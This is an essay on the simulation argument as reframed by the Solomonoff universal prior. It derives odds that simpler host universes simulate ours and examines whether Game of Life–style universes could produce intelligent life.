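# What the simulation argument must assume when simpler universes are more probable: simpler physics, resources spent on simulation, and compression by intelligence

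## The simulation argument and the prior that favours short programs

In epistemology, the simulation argument concerns whether the world we observe is a computer simulation run by other beings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published its best-known form in 2003, which depends on how many simulated people there will ever be. A less familiar form assigns probabilities to universes before considering any evidence, and gives more probability to universes whose laws take fewer bits to write down. If the inhabitants of a universe with shorter laws than ours (the host universe) simulate us, then we may be more likely to live in their simulation than in base reality, meaning a universe that nobody simulates. This version takes its probabilities from the mathematical theory of induction, and needs some far from obvious assumptions about what happens inside simple universes.

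### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom (2003), in *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, argues that at least one of three propositions is true: almost no civilisation at our level survives to become "posthuman", posthuman civilisations almost never run many simulations of their own history, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. A posthuman civilisation has most of the technology that physical law and limited materials and energy allow. Bostrom takes from the philosophy of mind the assumption that a computer would have conscious experiences if it reproduced the workings of a human brain in enough detail, say down to individual synapses.

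Bostrom cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. From these he estimates that simulating the mental history of everyone who has ever lived would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. Gwern repeats this figure in *Simulation Inferences* and thinks physical limits don't rule such simulations out. A computer with the mass of a large planet, using only design principles that engineers already understand, would perform about 10⁴² operations per second. It could therefore simulate all of human mental history by using less than a millionth of its capacity for one second. Simulating the surroundings would add little computation, because a simulator need only compute what the people inside would notice, and can fill in microscopic detail when somebody uses a microscope.

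For the counting, let fp be the fraction of human-level civilisations that reach the posthuman stage, fI the fraction of those that want to run simulations of their ancestors and can, and NI the average number of such simulations that each interested civilisation runs. If each simulation contains about as many people as the original history did, the number of people per history cancels out, and the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is

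fsim = (fp × fI × NI) / ((fp × fI × NI) + 1)

Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred reaches the posthuman stage, that one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, and that each interested one runs a million. The product is 100, so fsim is 100/101, or about 99 percent. If NI is as large as the engineering estimates suggest, at least one of three alternatives must hold: fp is very close to zero, fI is very close to zero, or fsim is not small.

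Bostrom converts this fraction into a degree of belief using what he calls a bland indifference principle. If x percent of people with experiences like ours live in simulations, and we have no information about which group we belong to, our credence that we live in one should be x percent. Similarly, if x percent of the population carries a DNA sequence with no visible effects, someone who has never been tested should have x percent credence that they carry it. The principle only converts a known fraction into a credence, and nobody knows fsim. Bostrom does not claim that we live in a simulation. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives the idea a "substantial probability" and declines to name a number.

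### Evidence from inside the world in doubt

Bostrom's simulators are the descendants of people like us, and they simulate people like their own ancestors, so he can estimate their computing power from our physics. But if we are in a simulation, the planet-sized computers and the limits on computation are facts about the simulated world, and it isn't clear why they should be evidence about the computer running it.

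The FAQ answers this worry by considering both cases. If we are in a simulation, then the underlying reality permits simulations and contains at least one, and the third alternative is true. If we are not, then our evidence about computing can be taken at face value and the original reasoning holds. Either way, one of the three alternatives is true.

That seems right as a defence of the three-way claim, but it leaves the simulators almost entirely undescribed. If we live in a simulation, we learn only that someone in the host universe can run one. Bostrom accepts this when he remarks that physics at the bottom level might allow vastly more powerful computers than ours does. If the host's physics can differ from ours, we can't use our own engineering estimates to work out which hosts to expect.

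The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2024), in *On whether we're living in a simulation*, points out that our descendants' computers have to fit inside our universe, so the universes they simulate will presumably be smaller than ours, in the sense that fewer bits and operations suffice to describe them. By the same reasoning, anyone who simulates us lives in a universe bigger than the one we see, and so can't be our descendant. Aaronson thinks people assumed a base reality the size of the universe we observe and considered the simulations it might contain, but forgot to consider the larger universes that might contain ours. In his view, they needed a prior (probabilities assigned before seeing the evidence) over our position in a possible chain of nested simulations, which they could then update on observations. Aaronson says he has no such prior, partly because of the infinities involved.

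Aaronson acknowledges that there are possible replies to his objection. Our universe might be a low-resolution approximation, with little detail in distant galaxies. Bostrom suggests much the same when he says that simulators need only produce convincing appearances. Aaronson finds such replies "metaphysically confusing" and thinks that they take away the argument's original simplicity. His objection makes it hard to estimate the probability that we are simulated by counting our descendants' simulation projects, though it does not show that we are not simulated.

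Counting simulated people raises a further problem. Suppose a woman with a chipped blue cup on her desk draws a map of the world as science describes it, and extends it into a future full of simulations. Most of the people on her map are simulated, but that may not make it likely that she is, because she began the map with what she can see. If no record of the cup survives, no simulated person will see that cup on that desk, so the only person on the map with her observations is not simulated. Appealing to the cup feels like an evasion, but it is hard to say why it is worse than appealing to a difference in anatomy. If all the simulated people had six fingers, a woman with five would surely have a good reason to think she was not one of them. Bostrom's principle covers people whose experiences differ only if the differences carry no information about who is simulated, and on a map drawn this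 way they do carry it.

A better argument compares possible worlds instead of asking where the woman is within one of them. If she finds it credible that unsimulated people go on to simulate a great many others, she should also find credible a world with much the same structure in which one of the simulated people has the chipped blue cup. That world predicts her observations just as well, and there is little reason to give it an enormously lower prior probability. This argument doesn't require deciding which simulated people are similar enough to her to count. However, it depends entirely on which prior probabilities over worlds are reasonable, and "much the same structure" is a vague guide to that.

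### Description length and the universal prior

Such a prior can be made exact by measuring the length of a world's description. The description length of a thing, K, is the number of bits in the shortest program that makes a fixed computer produce it. A string that repeats "01" half a million times has a very small K, since the program need only contain the pair and an instruction to repeat it. A million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have a K close to a million, because they contain no pattern that would allow a much shorter program. The same measure works for universes, provided that a program can run their laws. K0 is the length of the shortest program that runs our physics directly, without first running another universe whose inhabitants choose to simulate it. KU is the description length of a host universe's physics. Neither number depends on the size of the universe. A program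 of a few lines can generate an enormous universe, so a host could be far bigger than ours, as Aaronson's reasoning requires, and still have shorter laws.

Ray Solomonoff's universal prior gives each program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, which is the chance of producing that program by tossing a fair coin once for each bit. Each extra bit therefore halves the weight, and twenty extra bits divide it by about a million. Mark Xu's 2020 post *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* introduces the prior as a way to assign a probability to any finite string. The string's probability is the sum of the weights of the programs that output it, and the shortest of these programs usually contribute most of the total.

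The reasoner learns by discarding every program whose output disagrees with the observations and rescaling the weights of the remaining programs, which leaves the ratios between them unchanged. If a direct description of our physics and a program for some host universe both produce exactly the observations we make, the ratio of their weights will therefore always be the one the prior set.

Arithmetic provides part of the reason for giving short programs more weight. At most a hundred programs can each have a probability of 1 percent or more, and at most a thousand can each have a tenth of a percent or more, because the total can't exceed one. Since there are infinitely many programs, anyone who spreads probability over them must eventually give the long ones very little. The universal prior requires much more than this. Arithmetic alone allows someone to prefer longer programs over any finite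 range, and it doesn't require the probability to halve with each extra bit. The halving comes from the coin-tossing picture, which its defenders like because it treats every bit of the input evenly.

Description lengths depend on the reference machine, which is the computer or programming language used to measure them. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) lists this dependence as one of two well-known problems with the approach, the other being that no algorithm can compute the prior. Changing machines alters description lengths by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. Neth also reports the standard reply, that priors built on different machines converge as data accumulate. This may be good enough for most purposes, but the convergence is in predictions about future data. It doesn't help here, because two programs that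 predict the same data keep the ratio of probabilities their machine gave them. A translation program of 20 bits would be remarkably short, so a claim that one physics is 20 bits simpler than another could easily be true on one reasonable machine and false on another.

The prior also gives no weight to a universe that no program can run. Aaronson thinks the physical world is probably computable in this sense, citing what physicists have learned about quantum gravity. He rejects the view of Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff that consciousness depends on uncomputable processes in neurons. He adds that uncomputable physics wouldn't rule out a simulation, since the host universe might be uncomputable too.

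So far the prior ranks universes, but a reasoner's data are what one particular observer sees. To produce those observations, a program must run the universe and also pick out the observer. The bits needed to pick out the observer are the location cost. Singling out one of eight billion people by number, with no shortcut, takes about 33 bits. The view that applies the universal prior to the laws and the location together is called UDASSA (the universal distribution plus the absolute self-selection assumption). People usually credit it to Wei Dai, who proposed it on a mailing list in the late 1990s and has since given it up. On this view, an observer's probability depends on the length of the laws plus the location cost, so people who take fewer bits to locate get more weight, even within a single universe. This simple sum holds only if the shortest program divides into a part that runs the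 world and a part that finds the observer. That is plausible, but nobody has proved it, and a cleverer program might save bits by mixing the two.

### Simulation by a simpler universe

Suppose that some universe, the host, has shorter laws than ours. The difference in length, d = K0 − KU, is the simplicity gap, and the host's program starts out 2ᵈ times as probable as the direct description of our physics. If intelligent beings arise in the host and run our physics on a computer, our observations also occur inside the run of the shorter program. The prior depends only on the program's length, so it is no lower if the beings take an extraordinarily long time to appear.

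The usual illustration is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of square cells, each either live or dead. Its only laws are that at every step a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Suitable patterns of cells can act as a general-purpose computer, so in principle a Game of Life grid could compute our physics, whatever our physics turns out to be. Our own laws look much longer than these two rules. If beings in such a grid would eventually simulate us, the universal prior may favour the hypothesis that we live in their simulation over the hypothesis that we live in base reality, unless our laws also turn out to be extremely simple.

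When someone proposed this view in an online discussion, it met the objection that nesting should make a hypothesis exponentially less likely. A simulation is one program running inside another, the containing program must be longer, and a program's weight falls exponentially with its length. The objector conceded that the number of programs that simulate other programs might also grow exponentially, which would counteract this effect, and asked for a calculation or a theorem instead of intuition.

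The objection is correct about one kind of nesting. If a program contains the host's laws and, as a separate block of data, the full text of our laws, its length is about KU + K0, and its prior probability is lower than that of the direct description by a factor of 2 to the power KU. The reply was that the simplicity argument concerns a different arrangement, in which a short program runs a universe whose contents go on to produce laws that take longer to write down than the program itself. The input doesn't contain the text of our physics, because beings inside the host universe work it out.

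A short program can have a long output. A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on forever is only a few characters long, yet it eventually prints every number a million digits long, and almost all of those numbers need more than three million bits to specify individually. Picking out one of them from the program's output requires giving its position, which takes about as many bits as writing the number down. Similarly, a host universe shortens the description of our physics only if it produces our physics often enough, or prominently enough, that few bits are needed to locate it. The reply therefore meets the objection but falls well short of the theorem the objector wanted. Wei Dai's list *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* treats it as an open question what this kind of reasoning implies about the simulation argument.

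The same discussion did include a rough list of what would have to be true for simulation to be the more probable explanation. The figures are placeholders for orders of magnitude.

1. There are universes with physics about 20 bits simpler than ours in which intelligent beings control more than roughly one millionth of the matter or space.
2. Those beings choose to spend more than roughly one millionth of their matter or space on simulating us.
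3. Intelligent beings can compress the complicated parts of our physics better than any compression method that is itself simpler than the host's physics. They can't simply be running through all the simple universes in turn until they reach ours.

A gap of 20 bits corresponds to a factor of about a million, the same as the shortfall each of the two fractions allows. The fractions matter because the smaller the part of the host universe that runs our simulation, the more bits it takes to locate that part.

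The first premise combines a claim about which simple universes exist with a claim about the controlled share, the fraction of a host's matter that intelligent beings control. A universe can have very short laws and contain no life, or contain life that never spreads beyond a small region. The second premise combines the simulation share with the selection probability, the fraction of simulation effort that goes to universes with our physics. Beings might have a large simulation share, whether for science or amusement, but devote hardly any of it to them. A figure of one millionth for "simulating us" has to account for both quantities.

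The argument depends heavily on the third premise, which is the least intuitive. If the beings simulated every possible set of laws in order of length, they would eventually reach ours. But a short program could carry out the same blind search without a host universe or any beings. Picking our physics out of the results would take about as many bits as specifying it directly, so the host would gain nothing. For the host to help, its inhabitants must simulate physics like ours much more often than a blind search would, perhaps because they look for laws that produce chemistry or observers, or because they are solving some problem to which our laws are a good answer. This premise was proposed as fairly plausible on the grounds that constructing a workable set of physical laws is a complex problem and intelligence seems to make it far easier.

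The writer was undecided about the argument as a whole. If the universal prior were the right one, finding that our universe looked easy to simulate efficiently would be very strong evidence that we live in a simulation. But the prior might be the wrong choice, and a better one might also account for how long a program has to run.

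## How the premises combine into odds

The three premises concern physics, the spread of life and the interests of unknown beings, but the universal prior measures all of them in bits, so they fit into one formula. For a single host universe,

odds of simulation against base reality = 2ᵈ × c × b × q

where d is the simplicity gap, c the controlled share, b the simulation share and q the selection probability. The derivation below is original working from those definitions and not a result from the literature. "Base reality" in it means one particular hypothesis: that our physics runs directly and nobody simulates it.

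### One host universe

The direct description of our physics has weight 2⁻ᴷ⁰. Its program must also locate us in the universe it runs, which it does with probability ℓ. Our observations in base reality therefore have weight 2⁻ᴷ⁰ × ℓ.

The host's program has weight 2⁻ᴷᵁ. Locating us within the host means first selecting the part that runs our physics, which has probability s, and then selecting us within the simulated universe. If the simulators run our whole universe, the second step has probability ℓ, as before. Our weight as simulated observers is then 2⁻ᴷᵁ × s × ℓ. Dividing by the weight for base reality cancels ℓ and leaves 2ᵈ × s.

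To see what s is, imagine a host with 1,024 places of equal size, one of which runs our physics. Naming any one place takes 10 bits, so the location part of a program picks the right one with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If four places run our physics, four programs specify it, and their weights add up to 4 in 1,024. The share of places that run our physics is therefore also their share of the weight. Finney (2005) reasons the same way in *UD + ASSA*, a mailing-list post that sets out the UDASSA view. He defines a thing's weight as the fraction of all possible program strings that produce it, and concludes that even exact copies add to the weight. He also strongly suspects that most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs with separate parts for the universe and the observer, as the derivation assumes.

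Intelligent beings control a share c of the host's matter. A share b of that matter belongs to simulations, and a share q of the matter in simulations belongs to ones with our physics. The share of the host's matter that belongs to simulations with our physics is therefore s = c × b × q. Multiplying the three doesn't assume that they are independent, because b and q are each measured only within the matter counted by the previous share. In bits, the host starts with an advantage of d and loses one bit each time a share is halved, or about 3.3 bits for each tenfold reduction.

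Treating matter as weight assumes that programs pick places evenly. A place that is easy to describe, such as the centre of a grid, would get more than its share. The weight also depends on what the program counts. The computer scientist Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, locates an observer by numbering stars, planets and people. He estimates that about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so giving the Sun's place in order of creation takes about 75 bits. Picking out Earth from eight planets takes another 3 bits, and picking out one person from seven billion takes 33. Hutter notes that a program could use coordinates in space and time instead, which would take somewhat more bits.

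If programs identify observers by number, the odds depend on the fraction of the host's observers who live in simulations of our world. A computer running a million copies of us could then give us up to a million times the weight it would if it ran only one. If programs instead pick out pieces of matter, the two cases give us equal weight. Bostrom's formula counts people, while the premises here refer to matter or space, and I see no reason in the prior itself to expect the two counts to agree.

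The shares must also be averages over the host's whole history. A long wait before intelligent beings appear doesn't lengthen the host's laws, but a program that picks a place and time at random will usually pick a moment before they appear. If the host runs forever, as a Game of Life grid does, no program can give its infinitely many moments equal probability, and late ones must on the whole get less weight. Specifying a step near the 10¹⁰⁰th takes about 332 bits, unless its number has a short description. The formula also leaves out any penalty for translating the state of the host's computer into events in the simulated world, and people dispute that penalty.

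### Two readings of "one millionth"

The rough list of premises combined a gap of 20 bits with two thresholds of one millionth. This could mean that a millionth of all the host's matter runs our physics. Then c × b × q is 10⁻⁶, and since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, the odds are 1.05 to 1, or a probability of about 51 percent if these are the only two hypotheses.

The wording better fits another reading, in which the beings control a millionth of the host's matter and spend a millionth of that matter on simulating us. Only one part in 10¹² of the host's matter then runs our physics, so a 20-bit gap gives odds of about one in a million, and even odds require a gap of about 40 bits. The list still works if each millionth is treated as a separate limit. With a 20-bit gap, either fraction can then be as low as a millionth, provided that the other is close to one.

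The table gives the odds of simulation for some other values. Its second row shows one way to reach the first reading, and its fourth row shows one way to reach the second reading.

| c | b | q | Gap needed to break even | Odds at d = 10 | Odds at d = 20 | Odds at d = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 7.6 bits | 5 to 1 | 5,200 to 1 | 5.5 billion to 1 |
| 1/10 | 1/100 | 1/1,000 | 19.9 bits | 1 to 980 | about even | 1.1 million to 1 |
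| 1/10 | 1/100 | 10⁻⁶ | 29.9 bits | 1 to 980,000 | 1 to 950 | 1,100 to 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 | 39.9 bits | 1 to 980 million | 1 to 950,000 | about even |
| 1/2 | 1/10 | 10⁻³⁰ | 104 bits | 1 to 2 × 10²⁸ | 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 to 2 × 10¹⁹ |

The factor of a million between the two readings corresponds to 20 bits, which is a small part of a physical theory. Hutter's rule-of-thumb guess is that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 characters, and that the shortest such program might be only a tenth as long. At eight bits per character, the shorter length makes K0 about 16,000 bits. Even a gap of 40 bits would be only a quarter of one percent of that total, though these figures could easily be wrong by a large factor.

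The standard model also contains about 20 constants that physicists must measure because no theory predicts them. Writing one of these to six digits takes about 20 bits. A host with physics like ours but two fewer such constants would therefore have a gap of about 40 bits, enough to break even on the less favourable reading. This estimate leaves open whether anything could live there. The choice of reference machine can also shift d by 20 bits or more, so the difference between the readings is no larger than the uncertainty in d.

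### Adding up many hosts

Our observations may occur in many host universes, and the prior adds the weights of all the programs that produce them. The odds that we are simulated are therefore the sum of 2ᵈ × c × b × q over all hosts, each with its own gap and shares. If a thousand hosts have 20-bit gaps and each uses a billionth of its matter to simulate our physics, the odds are about 1 to 950 for each host but about even for all of them together.

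This makes the premises easier to satisfy, because they needn't hold in a typical simple universe. Among a million host universes with equally long laws, one that uses all its matter to simulate our physics contributes as much to the odds as all million would if each used a millionth of its matter.

It also means that we can't calculate the total by multiplying average shares. Suppose intelligent beings control all the matter in half of the hosts but never simulate anything, while in the other half they control almost no matter but use all of it to run simulations. The average controlled share and the average simulation share are both about one half, so multiplying them gives about one quarter, but hardly any matter runs a simulation.

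Hosts with longer laws than ours also count in the sum, although the argument usually starts with simpler hosts, which each have more weight. If a host's physics is 10 bits longer than ours, d is −10 and its program has about a thousandth of the weight of the direct description. But the number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit, so there could be far more hosts of this kind.

If the direct description of our observations is the shortest program of any kind that produces them, the hosts together cannot outweigh it by much, however many there are. This follows from a theorem Hutter relies on from algorithmic information theory (the mathematics of description length), which implies that when many long programs produce the same output, a short one must produce it as well. If all the hosts together gave our observations far more weight than the direct description does, some single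 program shorter than the direct description would also have to produce them. That program might work by running the hosts and using the results to encode our observations, so its existence wouldn't count against simulation.

"By much" is vague here. The theorem holds only up to a constant factor, or a somewhat larger factor for some strings. A constant worth 20 bits would be unremarkable, yet it could decide which side the odds favor in most of the cases in the table. The theorem rules out an enormous advantage that no short program could match, but it can't show which side is favored when the odds are close.

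### Whole universes and partial simulations

The derivation assumed that the simulators run our entire universe, which would take a very large computer. Aaronson writes in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation* that the observable universe can be described as a system of about 10¹²² qubits, the units of quantum information, if the cosmological constant really is constant. But the formula has no term for the size of the computer. It gives a simulation that fills a millionth of a small host the same weight as one that fills a millionth of a vast host with equally short laws, even though the small host may not have room for 10¹²² qubits.

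If a simulation covers the whole universe, the bits needed to locate us cancel out of the odds. Most places contain no people in either the simulated or the unsimulated universe, and by Hutter's numbering, locating one person takes 75 + 3 + 33 = 111 bits in both.

The cancellation fails if the simulators run only Earth, or only a few minds. Let h be the fraction of our universe's matter that consists of observers like us, and let h′ be the fraction of the simulation's hardware that represents such observers. The odds become

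2ᵈ × c × b × q × h′/h

In a whole-universe simulation that spreads its hardware evenly over the simulated matter, h′ equals h and the new factor is 1. In a simulation that contains only minds, h′ is close to 1, so the factor is about 1/h. Eight billion people at 50 kilograms each have a mass of 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms, and the ordinary matter in the observable universe has a mass of roughly 10⁵³ kilograms, so h is about 4 × 10⁻⁴². Simulating only minds therefore raises the odds by a factor of more than 10⁴¹, or about 137 bits. Simulating the whole Earth atom by atom would raise them by a factor of about 10²⁸, because most of the hardware would represent rock and metal.

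Taken at face value, this makes the simplicity gap almost irrelevant. If a millionth of a host's matter ran human minds in a world with our physics, the odds would still be 1 to 1 if the host's laws were 117 bits longer than ours. The formula also gives a sensible answer when the host is our own universe and the simulators are our descendants, so that d is zero. The odds are then the amount of matter that runs simulated people divided by the amount that makes up unsimulated ones, which is the ratio behind Bostrom's fraction with matter in place of people.

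But 10⁴¹ probably greatly overstates the gain, because picking matter at random is an inefficient way to find people. Any program that outputs a person's observations needs instructions for reading them from a brain or sense organ, whether or not anyone simulates that person. The program could reuse those instructions to search the entire universe for everything they fit, then number the matches. The search might take extremely long, but the universal prior doesn't penalize running time. If humans were the only matches, specifying one person among eight billion would take about 33 bits, plus the bits needed to set up the search. The partial simulation would save only the bits needed to set up the search.

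If the instructions also fit creatures on many other planets, finding Earth takes more bits. Hutter's numbering uses 78 bits for the star and planet together, so a simulation of Earth alone could gain a factor of about 3 × 10²³, and more if the program needs extra instructions to recognise stars and planets.

The simulators' choice of history further reduces the gain. When a program runs our laws from the beginning, Earth and its inhabitants appear without anyone selecting them. Simulators who run only one planet must choose a particular planet and past, so q has to cover that choice as well as the choice of physics. If they chose evenly among all the planets in Hutter's count, our chance of being on the chosen one would be about 1 in 2⁷⁸, which would cancel the 78 bits. They might instead favour inhabited planets, or planets with histories like ours, and keep some of the advantage. A partial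 simulation could therefore do better than a whole-universe one, but we can't work out by how much from the ratio of masses.

### The selection probability inside the second premise

If beings use a millionth of their matter to simulate us, as in the second premise, the product b × q is 10⁻⁶. If they use a tenth of their matter for simulations of every kind (b = 0.1), then one in 100,000 of those simulations, measured by matter, must have our physics (q = 10⁻⁵). Even if they use all their matter for simulations, q must be one in a million.

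A q of one in a million would be remarkably high. Hutter roughly estimates that our physics takes 16,000 bits to write down. Beings who chose laws by tossing a coin for each bit would arrive at ours with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁶⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁸¹⁶. The host could then never break even, since 2ᵈ × 2⁻ᴷ⁰ is just 2⁻ᴷᵁ. For q to reach one in a million, the beings' interests and methods must determine all but about 20 of the bits. This is a very strong form of the third premise, since it requires intelligence to narrow down the possible laws far better than blind search could.

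A larger gap would allow a much smaller q. If the host's laws were half as long as ours, 2ᵈ would be about 10²⁴⁰⁸, and q could be as low as 10⁻²⁴⁰² even if only a millionth of the host's matter ran simulations of any kind. The beings would still have to do enormously better than coin tossing.

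## Whether universes with simpler physics contain intelligent life

For the simplicity gap to reach thousands of bits, our laws must be thousands of bits long, and some much shorter laws must lead to beings who can run a computer. The second requirement combines three claims: that self-replicators arise in the simpler universe, that some of them become intelligent, and that its laws are shorter than ours. People often offer evidence for one of these claims as if it supported the others.

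### The length of our own laws

Hutter guesses that our physics takes 160,000 bits, or perhaps a tenth of that. He starts with a description in formal logic, allowing one page for the equations of particle physics and gravity and their 20 or so constants, one for the meaning of the symbols, and one for the underlying mathematics, such as the real and complex numbers. He then raises the total to ten pages because a program that runs the laws would be longer. He concedes that the axioms are probably inconsistent as they stand and that it isn't clear how to turn them into a working program. String theory wouldn't shorten the total much, because specifying the version that matches our universe takes about as much space as the theory's elegance saves.

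An argument made online gives a far lower figure of "tens or hundreds of bits" for our laws, and its writer called the low end deliberately conservative. The argument only needed our laws to be longer than those of a nearly empty universe, so the figure is more useful as a lower bound than as an estimate. At 20 bits each, the constants alone would take about 400 bits. Our laws could fit into tens of bits only if some deeper theory determined nearly all of those constants without extra bits.

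The estimates also differ in what they count. *A Bayesian Foundation for Physical Theories* (2010) scores a theory's algorithm and its constants separately, but the universal prior must count both, since the program can't run without either. It must also count the initial state of the universe. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) treats laws as information that compresses well, unlike initial conditions, although it adds that better theories can absorb some of those conditions. Hutter's page count doesn't include initial conditions separately, so it is much too low unless the early universe had a short description. He also leaves out the random outcomes of quantum events. A program can avoid listing those by running every possible outcome, but it then needs extra bits to find our history among the others.

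Any such estimate will remain uncertain, because the shortest description of a set of physical laws is in general uncomputable, as *Uncomputability and physical law* (2013) explains. A working program for our laws would put an upper limit on the length of their shortest description, but nobody has written one yet, and there is no general method for showing that a shorter program doesn't exist. The gap d is the difference between two such lengths, so an estimate of it could be too high or too low.

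### How the choice of machine changes the ranking

The shortest known programs for Conway's Game of Life, the two-state grid described earlier, take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes depending on the programming language, according to *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The longest is 720 bits longer than the shortest, so the choice of language can change the prior weight of the same universe by a factor of about 10²¹⁷.

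*Turing Minimalism and the Emergence of Complexity* (2014) notes that the constant separating two machines matters less as the strings get longer. But if our laws take a few hundred bits to describe, a constant of several hundred bits is longer than that description.

The choice of language matters only partly, because a language that shortens both universes by the same amount does not change d. But a language with built-in operations on grids shortens the Game of Life and does little for quantum field theory, and a language designed for particle physicists would do the opposite. If Hutter's lower figure of 16,000 bits for our laws is about right, the Game of Life is shorter in any of these languages, since even 96 bytes is only 768 bits. If our laws take 500 bits, which universe is shorter depends on the language.

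Someone could also define a machine that runs our physics whenever its input starts with a 1. Almost everyone would call that cheating, but it is mathematically valid, and there is no agreed definition of a fair machine.

### Why we might not live in the simplest inhabited universe

One objection to this approach is that if a universe simpler than ours produced intelligent life, we would probably be there instead of here. The person who raised it wasn't sure the reasoning was valid. Suppose a universe with laws 20 bits shorter than ours is as densely populated with natives as ours is with people. The 20 bits give that universe about a million times the weight of ours, so an observer is about a million times as likely to be one of its natives as one of us. Since we see our physics and not theirs, someone who started with even odds that such a universe exists should end up at about a million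 to one against it.

This calculation relies on an anthropic update, in which the reasoner considers only programs that contain observers and rescales their weights to add up to one. The natives then take probability that would otherwise go to us. Without the rescaling, the direct description gives our observations the same weight whether or not anyone lives in the simpler universe, so our observations are not evidence against the natives' existence. The objection therefore depends on the rescaling, which people dispute.

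The best-known reply doesn't question that step. It came from someone whose own argument about simulators didn't depend on a simpler host, because it assumed one about as complex as our universe. The first part of the reply is that the simplest inhabited universe will differ between programming languages, plausibly because specifying such a universe takes fewer bits than translating one language into another. Our universe is then unlikely to be the simplest inhabited one under any particular prior we write down, such as one based on Python. There may be one correct prior under which it is the simplest, but this doesn't help until somebody identifies that prior.

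The second part of the reply is that an enormous universe with very sparse life may take fewer bits to describe than one where life is common, though the difference could be quite small. Most early civilisations, meaning those that haven't yet spread far, would then live in universes where life is common. The huge, simple universes could still have more influence later, especially if their physics makes travel easy, because a few civilisations could eventually fill them. If natives of the simpler universe are a million times sparser than people are here, that cancels the 20-bit advantage, and we shouldn't be surprised to find ourselves in this universe.

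This explains why an early civilisation would find itself in a universe like ours. But if the sparse universes do fill up, nearly all their inhabitants live late, and it isn't obvious why we should compare ourselves only with the early ones. A believer in the simulation argument can answer that some of the late inhabitants are simulated people who think they are early, and that we may be among them.

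### Conway's Game of Life

The Game of Life is the usual candidate for a simple host because its laws are short. It belongs to the family of two-state grids in which a cell's next state depends only on its present state and its number of live neighbours. There are 2¹⁸ such rules, so once a program has described the family, it needs only 18 more bits to specify the Game of Life.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* estimates that specifying an inhabited Game of Life universe takes about 16 bytes, but gives a range of 10 to 1,000. Eight of those 16 bytes describe the starting pattern, on the guess that an 8-by-8 square of cells is enough to lead to intelligence. In support, the post notes that a pattern of 10 cells can grow forever and that a pattern of 12 cells copies itself in a variant called HighLife. Neither fact shows that the square is large enough, because endless growth isn't intelligence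 and HighLife has a different rule. The post's author says he is not an expert on the subject, and the eight bytes are best read as a placeholder.

Self-copying patterns exist in the Game of Life. The mathematician John von Neumann's original self-reproducing grid needed 29 states per cell, and *Cellular Automata* (2022) reports that the Game of Life needs only two. But the self-copying patterns hobbyists have built in it are huge and carefully engineered. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) points out that in grids of this general kind, the copying machinery is in the arrangement of the cells, not in the rule. So even if the rule is short, the pattern that would have to arise by chance may be very long.

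Random starting patterns don't look promising. *Conways game of life as an analogue to a habitable world* (2024) reports that if half the cells are live at the start, about 27 percent are live after one step, and the density eventually settles at about 2.87 percent. What remains, called ash, is mostly small stationary objects and patterns that repeat in place. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reports that more than a hundred volunteers had run random starts with a program that had catalogued 159,347 distinct types of ash object. Gliders, five-cell patterns that move diagonally, appear easily. But *Recursive Distinctioning* (2016) guesses that a glider gun, which produces an endless stream of gliders, is about as likely to emerge from a random start as all the air in a room is to gather in one corner.

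On an infinite random grid, however, every finite pattern occurs somewhere. A short program could also generate a starting state that contains every finite pattern, by laying out every possible square of cells in order of size. A self-copying pattern that needs an exact arrangement of 10,000 cells would occur in roughly one place in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. If it could spread through ash, it would eventually cover a far larger share of the grid than it did at the start.

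Several people expect this to happen after an enormously long time, partly because hobbyists have made progress on designing machines that clear ash. It seems possible, but nobody has shown that a replicator would survive collisions with the debris around it, or that its copies would vary in ways that natural selection could use. Life on Earth probably started from simple replicators and became complicated in small steps, which may not be possible in the Game of Life. If the first replicator has to be a vast machine, its copies may break before they can evolve.

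The Game of Life also differs from our physics in being irreversible, which affects whether intelligence could evolve in it. Many different states lead to the same next state, and the grid keeps no record of which one it came from. This helps living things in one way, because correcting an error uses up energy in our universe, while the Game of Life's rule can erase one without using any. But irreversibility also makes it easier for a whole region to fall into a dead state from which nothing inside it can recover.

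The other difference is that nothing in the Game of Life can easily speed up or slow down. Our laws are the same for every steadily moving observer, so a body at rest can start moving and remain the same body. In the grid, a moving pattern is a different pattern from a stationary one, and its shape fixes its speed. One critic doubted that intelligence would evolve without controlled motion, and compared animals, which meet varied conditions because they move around, with plants, which mostly don't. One reply was that the computations in brains and artificial neural networks don't involve velocity. The critic answered that such systems exist because of creatures that do move. That answer seems fair, but the comparison with plants is only suggestive, because creatures in a grid might gain the benefits of movement by growing in one direction and dying off in another.

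Other simple grids do better at the first stage. *Self-Replicating Hierarchical Structures Emerge in a Binary Cellular Automaton* (2023) describes a two-state grid with a rule called Outlier. Random starts typically become barren, dense or sparse. On a large enough sparse grid, a small fraction of the clusters survive and grow into formations that replicate by producing new clusters, without anyone having to design them or wait for an astronomically unlikely arrangement.

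The Outlier rule needs a longer description than the Game of Life because it has no recognisable structure that a short formula could capture. It is symmetrical under quarter turns, which leaves 140 distinct neighbourhoods of nine cells, so a program can specify it in about 140 bits, compared with 18 for the Game of Life. If our laws take 16,000 bits, the extra 122 bits make almost no difference to how much simpler the rule is than our physics, and with this rule replicators arise from ordinary random starts. The published evidence covers only replication, so whether anything intelligent would follow is as uncertain as it is for the Game of Life.

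### Replicating programs from random code

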